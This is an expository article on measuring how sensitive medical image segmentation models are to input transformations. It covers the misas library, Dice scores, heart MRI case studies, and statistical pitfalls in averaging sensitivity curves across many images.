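# Measuring how sensitive image models are to transformations, across many images and in a single number

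## Testing an image model by transforming its input

An image model is a computer program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns an answer about it, such as a label for the whole picture or the outline of an object in it. To find out what the answer depends on, a researcher can rotate the picture by 20 degrees, double its brightness or cut off its edges, then run the model again. Controlled changes like these are called transformations. Sensitivity analysis of image models is the study of how transforming the input changes the output.

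In 2019 Max Woolf posted a drawing on Twitter that Google's Cloud Vision service labelled a duck or a rabbit, depending on how he rotated it. The post inspired misas, an open-source Python library for running this kind of test on medical images. In *Sensitivity analysis for interpretation of machine learning based segmentation models*, Ankenbrand, Shainberg and colleagues (2021) described the library and tried it on two models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Their test shows how a model handles one picture. They left open how to use it to learn about the model in general, and how to express the model's sensitivity as a number.

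### Segmentation, reference masks and the Dice score

Both heart models perform segmentation, which means they assign a label to every pixel of an image. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes segmentation as pixel-level classification. In a slice through the heart, the labels might be left ventricle (the chamber that pumps blood to the body), right ventricle (the chamber that pumps it to the lungs), myocardium (the heart muscle) and background. Doctors use the outlines of these regions to compute the volume of the chambers and the mass of the muscle.

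Drawing the outlines by hand takes a trained expert about 20 minutes per patient, according to Bai, Sinclair and colleagues (2018) in *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks*. They built a network that does this in seconds. They used scans of 4,875 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 93,500 images in which a team of eight had traced the borders by hand. A reference mask is an outline that researchers take as correct when they score a model's prediction.

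The most common score in medical imaging is the Dice score, which measures how far two regions overlap. If A is the set of pixels that the model labels as left ventricle, and B is the set that carries this label in the reference mask, then

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Suppose the reference mask is a square of 3 by 3 pixels and the model predicts a square of the same size, one pixel too far to the right. Each square has 9 pixels and they share 6, so the score is 2 × 6 / 18, or about 0.67. With squares of 30 by 30 pixels, the same one-pixel slip leaves 870 of 900 pixels shared and the score is about 0.97. Reinke and colleagues list this harshness towards small structures among the pitfalls of the Dice score. It matters for sensitivity analysis because some transformations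 shrink the structure, and a one-pixel slip then costs more than it did at full size.

The misas library's documentation, *Local Interpretability*, includes a real example with a heart image of 256 by 256 pixels. The model labelled 840 pixels as left ventricle, the reference mask had 806, and the two shared 756, which gives a Dice score of 0.92. For the myocardium, the counts were 775, 731 and 618, and the score was 0.82. The background scored 0.998 because it fills nearly all of the image.

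A score of 1 is rarely a realistic target, since the reference mask is an approximation. When Bai and colleagues had three experts outline the same 50 hearts, the average Dice scores between pairs of experts were 0.92 to 0.94 for the left ventricle and 0.87 to 0.89 for the right. The network scored 0.94 and 0.90 against hand-drawn masks of 600 other people's hearts, so it agreed with human outlines about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

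The choice of reference can also change a score. In *Multi-Reference Evaluation of Deep Learning Tumour Segmentation in Multi-Sequence Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma MRI*, Pandilova, Petrov and colleagues (2026) scored one fixed set of predicted tumour outlines against masks that radiologists had drawn on three kinds of MRI scan of the same patients. The scores were 0.726, 0.685 and 0.673. A sensitivity test uses the same reference throughout, so the choice of reference should affect how high the scores are more than how they change.

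### From a transformation to a curve

The test starts with an image x, its reference mask m and a model f. The researcher picks a transformation T and a range of settings θ that control its strength. For a rotation, θ is the angle, and misas by default covers the full circle in steps of 5 degrees, which gives 72 settings. The neutral setting, 0 degrees for a rotation, leaves the image unchanged. At each setting, the researcher transforms the image and runs the model on the result to get a predicted mask, f(T(x, θ)).

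Before scoring, the reference mask has to fit the new image. Brightening a picture does not move the heart, so the original mask still applies. A rotation does move it, and even a perfect prediction would look wrong against an unrotated mask, so the mask must turn by the same angle. Zooming and cropping also call for a matching change. If T(m, θ) stands for the adjusted mask (which is just m for brightness or contrast), the score is

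s(x, θ) = Dice( f(T(x, θ)), T(m, θ) ).

Plotting s(x, θ) against θ gives a sensitivity curve of the image x for each label. The curve's height at the neutral setting is the model's ordinary score on that image. A flat curve means the transformation does not affect output quality over the plotted range. A steep fall on both sides of the neutral setting means the model performs well only on images close to the original.

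Part of a fall in score can come from rounding when the mask is transformed. After a turn of 20 degrees, the mask's pixels no longer line up with the square grid, so the software has to round them onto it, which shifts the edges slightly. Pandilova and colleagues had a stronger form of this problem when they moved masks between scans with different pixel sizes and slice positions. For patients whom two radiologists had both annotated, masks from different kinds of scan agreed less well than masks from different radiologists, by 0.129 on the Dice scale. The gap shrank to 0.083 when both comparisons went through the same transfer between grids, so about a third of it came from the transfer. Rotating a mask within a single image should lower the score much less, though it probably still has some effect for a structure as thin as the heart wall.

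Cropping can make the curve jump to a perfect score at settings that cut a structure out of the image entirely. The cropped reference mask then contains no pixels of that structure, and if the model predicts none either, the Dice formula gives 0 divided by 0. In that case, misas returns a score of 1 because predicting nothing is correct.

The model only has to return a mask when it receives an image, so these tests work without access to the network's internals or its training data. Without a reference mask, a researcher can still lay the predictions over the transformed images and judge them by eye, and misas produces picture series and animations for this. Scores other than Dice also work. The library offers precision (the share of predicted pixels that are right) and recall (the share of reference pixels that the model found), and Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding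 metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, counted 97 different metrics in biomedical image competitions over about 15 years.

Researchers regularly run tests of this type. *Towards the Automatic Segmentation, Modeling and Meshing of the Aortic Vessel Tree* (2025), the overview of a contest to outline the body's main artery, describes small rotations that imitate a patient lying slightly askew, as well as intensity changes and added noise. Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, ran the general-purpose Segment Anything Model on 1,051 CT slices of the spleen and found its output stable under moderate simulated shifts in scan conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model for microscope images held up well under blur, noise and JPEG compression, but its performance dropped more under strong changes in contrast,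 brightness and stain colour.

### A heart model on unfamiliar data

In their first case study, Ankenbrand and colleagues wanted masks outlining the heart to train another model. The Data Science Bowl Cardiac Challenge data, a public collection of MRI scans from 1,140 patients, included left ventricle volumes but no masks. Bai and colleagues had built a network that could draw masks, but they had trained it only on UK Biobank scans, all made under one protocol on one model of scanner. They had warned that it might not work well on scans from elsewhere.

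Without any changes, the network segmented the new images poorly. On the first image, it found parts of the left ventricle and the myocardium but missed the right ventricle, and the results on most of the other images looked no better. The group then took one image for which it had a reference mask and tested the network on all eight orientations that 90-degree rotations and mirror flips can produce. When the image was rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the segmentation looked perfect. The original orientation was wrong because the network usually takes its input from NIfTI files, while the new images came as DICOM files, which store the image axes differently.

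The next test varied image size, because images in the collection ranged from 120 to 736 pixels. With the orientation corrected, segmentation failed at 50 pixels and was very good at 100. It began to get worse at 350 pixels for the right ventricle and at 400 for the other structures. The paper is inconsistent about the upper limit. According to its text, performance breaks down above 256 pixels, but the caption to the plotted Dice scores gives a stable range of roughly 120 to 320. The plotted scores are the better guide, and 256 makes more sense as a safe choice inside the stable range. The group's published notebook, misas' *Case Study* on model suitability, treats it that way.

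The remaining tests revealed few problems. The network performed just as well on images rotated by -80 to +40 degrees, and changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected it. It also worked with little of the surrounding body in the image, as long as the whole left ventricle was visible. Bai and colleagues had randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and brightened or darkened their training images. This practice, called data augmentation, may well explain the results. Ankenbrand and colleagues expect the amount and type of augmentation to directly affect a model's sensitivity to the same transformations.

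From this work, the group learned to prepare the data in two steps, by rotating the images 90 degrees and scaling them to 256 pixels.

### A model fine-tuned on four people

In the second case study, the group examined its own model, which had to outline the heart in horizontal cross-sections of the chest from an MRI scanner with a very strong magnet. The outlines were meant to help operators even out the scanner's magnetic field. The group had fine-tuned (further trained) a network for a different view of the heart on only 90 images from 4 people. For one validation image, misas' *Case Study* on model robustness lists these Dice scores for the eight orientations.

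| Orientation | Background | Left ventricle | Myocardium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged) | 0.996 | 0.783 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0.963 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.657 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.625 | 0.439 |
| 6 | 0.979 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.641 |

In four of the eight orientations, the model misses the left ventricle completely and finds almost nothing of the heart. The background score never drops below 0.96 in any orientation, so an average of the three columns would still be about 0.33 in those four.

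The model never segmented the heart properly when a mirror flip put it on the left side of the picture. When the image was rotated by 180 degrees, the model still tended to mark a heart on the right-hand side, where there was none. It had evidently learned to use position in the frame as a feature. This can be sensible, because these cross-sections show the left side of the chest on the right of the picture, and the left ventricle is on that side in the great majority of people. However, relying on position can cause errors when a file is mirrored.

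The group also simulated a scanner fault. An MRI machine first records how strongly each pattern of stripes, from broad to fine, is present in the picture. These measurements make up k-space, with the broad stripes at its centre, and a computer calculates the image from them. A single wrong value in k-space, called a spike, adds a herringbone pattern to the whole image. Ankenbrand and colleagues varied the spike's position and intensity, and the segmentation failed unless the spike was weak and very close to the centre. No training image had contained such a pattern, and in some cases the model predicted a striped heart muscle.

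The group concluded that the model is quite sensitive to most transformations, with Dice curves that peak sharply around the neutral setting. Some results in the notebook show less sensitivity. It reports stable performance for rotations from -40 to +80 degrees, a range too wide for a sharp peak. Cropping didn't reduce performance as long as the whole heart stayed in the frame, and the model worked even with a very uneven magnetic field on the one image the group tried. Their advice still seems right, which is to use the model as it is on local scans with the same protocol and no artefacts, and to retrain it with more augmentation before using it on scans from elsewhere.

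### What one image can tell

Ankenbrand and colleagues distinguish local interpretability, which means understanding a model's prediction for a particular input, from global interpretability, which means understanding the general features that determine its predictions. Their method gives local interpretations, and they concede that what it shows about one image does not always apply to another.

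The range of -80 to +40 degrees comes from a single picture of a single heart. It could be lopsided because of the network or because of the way that heart happened to lie, and one curve is not enough to tell which. A general claim about the 90-degree turn is better supported, because the difference between file formats gives a reason to expect the same error in other images from the same source. The curve only prompted the search for that explanation.

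The choice of image also biases the test. Ankenbrand and colleagues advise starting from an image on which the model does well. This is sensible, since a score that starts near zero has little room to fall, but it means the test shows only how the model behaves on images it handles well. The test is also limited to changes that someone can write as a transformation. It can't measure the effect of subtle differences between groups of patients, by race or gender for example, unless a researcher can introduce them into an image artificially.

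A steep curve shows that a model is sensitive to a transformation, which they write is "neither a bad nor a good thing per se" and depends on the question at hand. A model that still drew a heart after someone had cropped the heart out of the image would be insensitive and wrong. The fine-tuned model's dependence on orientation is harmless in a hospital where every scan has the same orientation, but it could ruin a study that pools scans from ten hospitals, where orientations may differ.

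The group named two tasks for future work. One was a batch mode that would run the test on many example images at once, as a step towards global interpretability. The library has since gained one, which misas' *Batch Mode* documents. The other, which they gave high priority, was to develop quantitative measures of sensitivity. Each point on their curves was already a number, but a reader still had to judge by eye where a plateau ended or whether a peak counted as sharp. The group itself gave two upper limits for image size, 256 pixels and about 320, when describing the same plot.

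## From one image to many

Ankenbrand and colleagues did not spell out why running the test on many images would lead towards global interpretability. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The sensitivity curve of one image may not hold for other images.
2. A sample of images can represent the images the model will meet in use.
3. The average over the sample is close to the average over all those images.
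4. That average is a fact about the model in general.

The average in question is the average curve. With n images x₁ to xₙ, its height at the setting θ is

A(θ) = ( s(x₁, θ) + s(x₂, θ) + … + s(xₙ, θ) ) / n.

Even if someone measured A(θ) perfectly, it might not be a fact about the model, because a mean can differ from every score it averages. The other premises depend on how much images differ and how the researcher picks them.

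### Different heads, different best angles

Güllmar, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of biases in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, ran a test much like misas's on brain scans. One network they tested, TractSeg, outlines 72 bundles of nerve fibres. They took scans of seven healthy volunteers, aligned each brain to a standard template and tilted it in steps of 2 degrees, up to 16 degrees either way, about two axes, one for nodding and one for tilting sideways. This gives 17 × 17 = 289 versions of each brain. The scores form a map whose peak marks the tilt at which the network does best.

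The peaks were in different places for different people, so one person's result doesn't hold for everyone. Among the six people whose maps the paper shows, three had a peak near the untilted position. The model did better after a nod in one direction for one person, and after a nod in the other direction for two. The group suspects that the cause is differences in anatomy or imperfect alignment with the template. A later version of TractSeg, trained on images randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees, had broader peaks in about the same places.

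The lack of reference masks for these scans weakens this evidence. The group instead merged each person's 289 predictions into a consensus and scored every prediction against it. They call the resulting maps only qualitative. Still, a consensus over a symmetrical range of tilts would, if anything, raise scores near the middle of the range, so the off-centre peaks are probably real.

Some of the pattern did carry over from person to person. In all six people, the maps of the left and right corticospinal tracts, which carry movement signals from the brain to the spinal cord, mirrored each other. The best reason for testing many images is that one person's map could not have revealed that the mirroring was general but the position of the peak was not.

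### Who is in the sample

A sample represents the images a model will be used on only if both come from the same source. Güllmar and colleagues also trained a network to outline the cerebellum, using scans from Essen University Hospital, and tested it on three groups: other people scanned at Essen, adolescents from a 2017 segmentation contest, and people from a public repository. They rotated the scans of 11 people per group through 360 degrees about two axes, in 20-degree steps, and averaged the maps within each group.

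The same network produced three different average maps. When trained without data augmentation, it worked only on scans oriented like the training scans, and the three groups' files were not all oriented the same way. On the repository scans, it performed best after they were rotated by about 90 degrees. An average curve therefore describes a model on a particular population of images, and anyone making a claim about the model "in general" has to name that population.

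Augmentation with mirror flips and rotations clearly improved scores on the contest and repository scans. It did not improve scores on the Essen scans, and a variant that added rotations of 30 or 50 degrees made the results significantly worse. A developer who had sampled only Essen patients would therefore have concluded that augmentation was useless or harmful.

An average curve also depends on the mix of images in the sample. Of the 30 Essen test scans, 21 had one orientation and the other nine were split between two more. If a hospital produces these orientations in a different mix, a researcher can compute an average curve for each orientation and weight it by that orientation's share of the hospital's scans. Weighting cannot correct for a type of image that is missing from the sample.

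Ankenbrand and colleagues advise starting from an image on which the model does well. Following this advice for a whole batch is a problem because it selects favourable cases, which affects the average curve more than one might expect.

Suppose half of the hearts are positioned so that a model scores 0.9 at 0 degrees and 0.7 at 10 degrees, and the other half so that the scores are swapped. The average over all images is then 0.8 at both angles. If a researcher keeps only the images that score above 0.8 at the neutral setting of 0 degrees, the first half remains, and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.7 solely because of the selection. Such cases exist, since some volunteers' best angle was not zero.

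Selecting images that work well can also hide a fall. Suppose a turn of 20 degrees takes the model from 0.9 to 0.85 on clear images, but from 0.6 to 0.1 on blurry ones. The average fall is 0.275 for an even mix, but only 0.05 for the clear images alone. So this selection raises the curve at the neutral setting, and can make the model look more or less sensitive than it is.

The researcher should therefore choose images for a batch without looking at the model's scores. The demonstration in the misas documentation, for example, excludes files that contain only text or several pictures at once, then picks at random from the remaining files that record a slice location and a trigger time (the moment in the heartbeat).

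### How far off the average can be

Even a fair random sample has an average that differs somewhat from the population's. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, measured how large this error tends to be. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which describes how widely they spread around their mean, and n is the number of independent cases, then the standard error of the mean is

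SE = σ / √n,

and a 95% confidence interval reaches from 1.96 standard errors below the sample's mean to 1.96 above it. They checked this formula against the bootstrap, a method that draws thousands of new samples from the test set, with replacement, and looks at how far their means scatter. The two agreed closely.

Their network's Dice scores for part of the hippocampus, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a mean of 89.7 and a standard deviation of 2.8. With 110 people, the interval extended 0.52 points on either side of the mean. Scores for brain tumours, which are harder to outline, had a mean of 80.3 and a standard deviation of 11.9. Even with 334 people, the interval extended 1.28 points on either side. For an interval one point wide in total, they recommend about 100 to 200 cases when the standard deviation is around 3, and over 1,000 for difficult tasks.

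Few papers on medical segmentation let a reader judge this. El Jurdi and colleagues found that only 11 of 133 papers published in three journals in 2022 reported confidence intervals or standard errors. Test sets are also often small. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) reports a median of 21 cases per independent test set, and a confidence interval for 20 cases was typically 9 to 10 points wide.

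A sensitivity curve has a separate standard error at each setting. The scores usually vary most where the curve falls, because the model has failed on some images but not yet on others. For example, if the scores of 20 images have a standard deviation of 0.03 at the neutral setting, the confidence interval extends 0.013 on either side of the average. At an angle where ten of those images still score 0.9 and the other ten score 0, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the interval extends 0.20 on either side. The average is therefore usually least certain where researchers are trying to find the limit of safe use.

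On the other hand, the test uses the same images at every setting, which helps when the question is how far the score falls. The researcher can compute the fall for each image and average those. If r is the correlation between the scores at the two settings, the variance of the fall is

σ₀² + σ_θ² − 2 r σ₀ σ_θ.

If both standard deviations are 0.12 and r is 0.9, the standard deviation of the fall is 0.054, so the size of the fall is more than twice as precise as the height of the curve.

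More settings do not make up for missing images. Rotating 10 images to 72 angles gives 720 scores, but still only 10 images.

### 400 slices from 10 patients

The standard error formula assumes that the cases are independent, but slices from one MRI scan are not, since they show the same heart in the same position on the same machine. Suppose a researcher has 400 slices from 10 patients, 40 from each, and the scores of two slices from the same patient have a correlation ρ of 0.5.

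The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. For one patient with m slices, the sum of the scores has the variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that patient's mean, and averaging over K independent patients divides it by K:

Var(A) = σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (K m).

If all K × m slices were independent, the variance would be σ² / (K m). Clustering multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here that factor is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 400 slices carry as much information about the mean as 400 / 20.5, or about 19.5, independent slices. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the confidence interval extends 0.053 on either side of the mean, compared with 0.012 if the slices were treated as independent.

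The table shows the same calculation for other samples, always with a correlation of 0.5.

| Patients | Slices per patient | Slices in total | Equivalent number of independent slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 19.95 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With 10 patients, the result can never exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20, however many slices each contributes. This assumes a correlation of 0.5. At 0.1, the 400 slices from 10 patients are worth about 82 independent ones, and at 0.9 about 11. The correlation may well be high for rotation, because a heart that is tilted in one slice is tilted in all of them. A researcher with access to a collection like the Data Science Bowl data, which covers 1,140 patients, would do better to take one or two slices from each of hundreds of patients than every slice from a few.

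A patient with many slices can also dominate the mean, which Reinke and colleagues list among the pitfalls of aggregating scores. If one patient contributes 60 slices with a score of 0.9 and four others contribute 10 slices each with a score of 0.6, the mean over slices is 0.78, though the model does that well on only one of the five patients. Averaging within each patient first, as they recommend, gives 0.66. For a sensitivity test, this means computing one average curve per patient and then averaging those curves. A bootstrap should likewise draw whole patients, with all their slices and settings, rather than single scores.

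### What the batch mode of misas does

The batch mode takes a list of DICOM image files, a model, and the transformations to run, each with its range of settings. The user can also supply reference masks in the same order as the images. In the misas documentation, the developers ran nine tests on Bai and colleagues' heart network using Data Science Bowl images. The tests included rotation, zoom, contrast and the position of a spike artefact.

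The output is a list of tables. Each row has the setting, the Dice scores for background, left ventricle, myocardium and right ventricle, and the name of the image file. The documentation is inconsistent about whether there is one table per image, as in the entry for the main function, or one per transformation, as in the entry for the plotting function. One table per transformation fits better with the file name column, which would be redundant in a table about a single image.

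One type of plot shows the average curve with each image's score as a dot, another shows the average with the standard deviation as error bars, and the third draws a box plot at each setting. The error bars show how much the images differ, and they don't shrink as the sample grows. To see how uncertain the average is, a reader has to divide them by √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 independent images. The tables have no column for the patient, so users who want to average within patients have to add one.

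The developers describe the batch mode as a way of "getting a first impression" of a model's performance on a dataset before a detailed evaluation, a more modest purpose than the one in the 2021 paper.

The developers seem never to have announced the batch mode in a release, which makes it hard to date. It was still future work in February 2021, and the public code last changed in November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The batch mode must have appeared between those dates. It is not mentioned in the notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of misas*, which run up to version 0.1.0 of July 2022, or in the change list in PyPI's *Model Interpretation through Sensitivity Analysis for Segmentation*, the library's page in the main index of Python packages. Version 0.1.1 followed in August 2022. The batch documentation still refers to image objects from fastai,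 a library that version 0.1.0 replaced for this purpose, so the developers probably wrote it before July 2022.

None of the library's versions appears to compute a single number for a model's sensitivity, a task to which the 2021 paper gave high priority. The batch functions return tables and plots, and the release notes don't mention such a measure. The developers' plans appear on an undated page from the Center for Computational and Theoretical Biology, *Model interpretability in medical image segmentation*. They include automatic reports for one or several inputs and comparisons between models, but no single measure of sensitivity.

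### Images that score 1 at every setting

Reference masks are expensive, so the batch mode can run without them. It then asks the model for a mask of each untransformed image and treats that prediction as the truth. The score becomes

s(x, θ) = Dice( f(T(x, θ)), T(f(x), θ) ),

which measures consistency, the agreement of the model's outputs with each other, whether or not they are correct. At the neutral setting the prediction meets itself and scores 1. The curve can therefore never show that the model would do better at another angle, as it did for three of the volunteers in the TractSeg experiment. Güllmar and colleagues could see this because their consensus gave the neutral setting no special standing, though they warn that a consensus works only when enough of the predictions are meaningful.

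A worse fault appears when the model detects nothing in the original image, which leaves the reference mask empty. If the model also detects nothing after each transformation, misas compares two empty masks at every setting and returns a score of 1 each time. The curve is then flat at a perfect score, even though the model never detected the heart.

The misas documentation reports this in its plot with single dots, where some images have a Dice score of 1 across the whole range. The developers suggest that either the slice contains none of the structures or the model missed them, and note that hand-drawn masks could give different results. Their demonstration includes a run with supplied masks, but the network had predicted those masks too, so that run has the same fault.

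The effect on the average is simple to work out. If a share p of the images has empty masks throughout, and M(θ) is the average over the rest, then

A(θ) = p + (1 − p) M(θ).

With 3 such images in 10, the average is 0.3 + 0.7 M(θ), so it stays at or above 0.3 even where the model fails completely on the other seven. The average also understates the drop in performance. If M(θ) falls from 1 to 0.2, the average falls only from 1 to 0.44. Anyone who knows p can recover M(θ) by computing (A(θ) − p) / (1 − p) separately for each label, since the right ventricle may be missing from more predictions than the left.

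Empty predictions can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the model misses the right ventricle in the original image because the file has the wrong orientation, as happened in the first case study, but finds it after a 90-degree turn. The reference mask is empty and the new prediction isn't, so the curve drops to a Dice score of 0 even though the model has improved. The correction for p doesn't help, because the image doesn't score 1 at every setting.

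Hand-drawn masks remove the circularity, but some will correctly be empty, such as those for slices beyond the end of the heart. According to the documentation of *MeshMetrics* (2025), software that computes distances between outlines, many empty cases can "saturate the aggregated metrics". The program flags them so that users can report them separately. The same would work for a batch of sensitivity curves. Users could average the curves for images that contain the structure and, for the other images, report the share in which the model wrongly draws it at each setting.

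## When the average curve misleads

An average curve can fail to describe any of the images in a sample, even if the sample is fair and the images are scored against hand-drawn masks. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on image A after a turn of -20 degrees and 0.1 after a turn of +20. On image B the scores are reversed, perhaps because that patient lay tilted to the other side. Each image's score changes by 0.8 between the two angles, but the average is 0.5 at both, so the average curve looks like that of a mediocre model that rotation doesn't affect.

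The argument for pooling images was based on the assumption that the average curve describes the model in general. Whether it does depends on how similar the images' curves are in shape, which a researcher can calculate.

### Splitting the variance

Put the scores in a table with one row per image and one column per setting. Each score is then a sum of four parts:

s(xᵢ, θⱼ) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

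Here μ is the mean of the whole table. The image effect aᵢ is the mean of row i minus μ, so it is high for easy images and low for hard ones. The setting effect bⱼ is the mean of column j minus μ. The remainder cᵢⱼ is the interaction, which belongs only to this image at this setting. The image effects average to zero, as do the setting effects, and the interactions average to zero along every row and column. The cross terms therefore vanish when one squares the deviations from μ and averages them:

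mean of (s − μ)² = mean of a² + mean of b² + mean of c².

For images A and B, every row mean and every column mean is 0.5, so all the image and setting effects are zero. Each interaction is +0.4 or -0.4, which squares to 0.16. The total variance is also 0.16, so all of it is interaction. The average curve is μ + bⱼ, so it doesn't show any of this variance.

The table compares this case with three others. In the last one, ten images are tested every 5 degrees from 0 to 50. Each image scores 0.9 until it fails completely, the first at 5 degrees, the second at 10, and so on up to the tenth at 50.

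| Scores | Average curve | Image variance | Setting variance | Interaction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap 0.9 and 0.1 | flat at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| One image always scores 0.9, the other always 0.1 | flat at 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| One image falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the other from 0.6 to 0.4 | falls from 0.75 to 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ten images drop from 0.9 to 0 at different angles | falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.066 |

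The first two cases have the same average curve, although rotation changes everything in one and nothing in the other. The case with ten images is easier to overlook because its average curve looks reasonable. At 25 degrees, five outlines are as good as ever and five are worthless, but a reader who saw only the average of 0.45 would expect outlines of about half the usual quality.

The batch tables of misas contain all the data this calculation needs. Some of the interaction it measures will be uninteresting, because it comes from rounding errors in rotating the masks and from the limited room that low scores have to fall.

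### The same problem in tabular models

Statisticians know this problem from models that predict from a row of named values, called features, such as a person's age and income. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot to show how such a model uses one feature. The analyst sets that feature to a value v in every row, leaves the rest of the row alone, and averages the predictions. If cᵢ now stands for the other features of row i, and N is the number of rows, then

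PD(v) = ( f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, c_N) ) / N.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each row. They called it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ).

The partial dependence curve is the mean of the ICE curves. If we treat the setting as the feature and the image as the other features, a sensitivity curve corresponds to an ICE curve, and the average curve corresponds to the partial dependence curve. The only difference is that ICE and partial dependence curves plot predictions, while sensitivity curves plot how good the predictions are.

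To show what averaging can hide, Goldstein and colleagues created 1,000 rows of artificial data. The outcome changed with one feature at a slope of 5 in about half the rows and −5 in the others. A model trained on these data learned both patterns, but its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the feature didn't matter. The ICE curves showed one group of lines rising and another falling.

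They found a milder version in data on Boston house prices. On average, the age of the homes in a neighbourhood hardly changed the predicted price, but the individual curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the full price range. Predictions tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also defined a centred version. It subtracts each curve's value at a fixed point v*:

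centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ) − f(v*, cᵢ).

They preferred the lowest or highest value of the feature as the fixed point. For a transformation, the neutral setting is the natural choice, and each centred curve then shows how much its image gains or loses relative to that setting.

Centring hides how high or low each curve was. An image whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.75 has the same centred curve as one whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.35, though the first outline may still be usable and the second probably isn't. Opposite trends also still cancel when centred curves are averaged. If the curves of A and B both start from zero at -20 degrees, they end at -0.8 and +0.8, and their mean is still zero.

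### Showing the spread

The simplest remedy is to plot more than the mean. A quantile band shows the median score across images at each setting, along with, say, the 10th and 90th percentiles. With the ten failing images, the band at 25 degrees would stretch from 0 to 0.9, which would help the reader see that no image scores the mean of 0.45. The box plots in misas also show the spread of scores.

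A band treats each setting separately, so it doesn't show whether the same images stay at the bottom. It looks the same for A and B as for the pair of images that never change. Estimating its edges also takes many images, because with only 20, the 5th percentile depends on the lowest one or two scores.

Another option is to plot the share of images that score below a threshold. This is close to what a hospital wants to know if someone has to redraw every failed outline. Basu reported this share alongside the mean in the test of the Segment Anything Model on spleen scans. Before any alteration, 7 of the 1,051 slices failed by scoring below 0.5. A few very bad slices pulled the mean Dice score (0.915) below the median (0.944).

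The mean and the number of failures did not always worsen together. One change in brightness lowered the mean by 0.0011, while failures fell from 7 to 6. Raising the contrast by a fifth lowered the mean by 0.0006, but failures rose from 7 to 8. These differences are far too small to matter, and Basu found no significant increase in failures under any of the ten alterations. Still, a mean over a thousand slices would barely change if a few more of them failed.

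A threshold discards information. A fall from 0.95 to 0.51 doesn't count as a failure, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. The total number of failures can also stay the same while different images fail. In the pair A and B, one image fails at each angle, but not the same one. To address this, Basu used McNemar's test, which counts the slices that switch from success to failure and those that switch the other way.

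### Groups that respond differently

If the researcher picks the right groups of images, a separate average curve for each group can explain why images differ, which a band or a threshold cannot. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) rotated photographs by 90 degrees and counted how often the network AlexNet changed its label. The label changed for 60.6% of bird photographs but only 17.8% of flower photographs. One obvious reason is that many flowers look much the same when rotated. The researchers also fine-tuned the network separately on each collection, so part of the gap could come from the training.

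Differences between groups of people are less obvious and matter more. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 artificial faces and altered the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution of samples of them. In each of 256 rounds, a face recognition system searched for 167 altered faces in a database of 167 faces, which included only 83 of the people being searched for.

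As the images got worse, the system missed more true matches, and the gaps between groups widened. Black and Asian women generally had the highest rates of missed matches. False matches, by contrast, were most common near the original image quality, where Black women were often the worst affected, and the gaps shrank as the images degraded. A single accuracy curve for everyone would show none of these differences. However, the experiment relies on software to label the race and gender of each artificial face, and Cuellar and colleagues assume the labels are correct.

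*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) illustrates how large such a hidden gap can be. Averaged over eight pedestrian detectors, the share of people missed differed by 0.44 percentage points between dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians. The gap was 0.15 points by day and 3.16 at night. Real day and night scenes differ in more than brightness, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of brightness as a transformation would.

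The gap can be far larger in segmentation. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) filtered out fine detail from the signals inside three networks and compared the effect on two image collections, CVC (polyps in the bowel) and ISIC (skin lesions). A convolutional network's Dice score on CVC fell from 0.960 to 0. Its average drop was 0.80 to 0.84 larger on CVC than on ISIC (95% confidence interval), so it can have lost at most about 0.2 on ISIC. Averaging over both collections would give a loss of roughly half the score, which doesn't describe the network's behavior on either one.

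The gap also depended on the type of network. For a transformer, the interval was 0.24 to 0.36. Since this filter acted inside the networks, the figures don't measure the effect of blurry input. Filtering the CVC images themselves at the same nominal strength lowered the convolutional network's score by only 20%.

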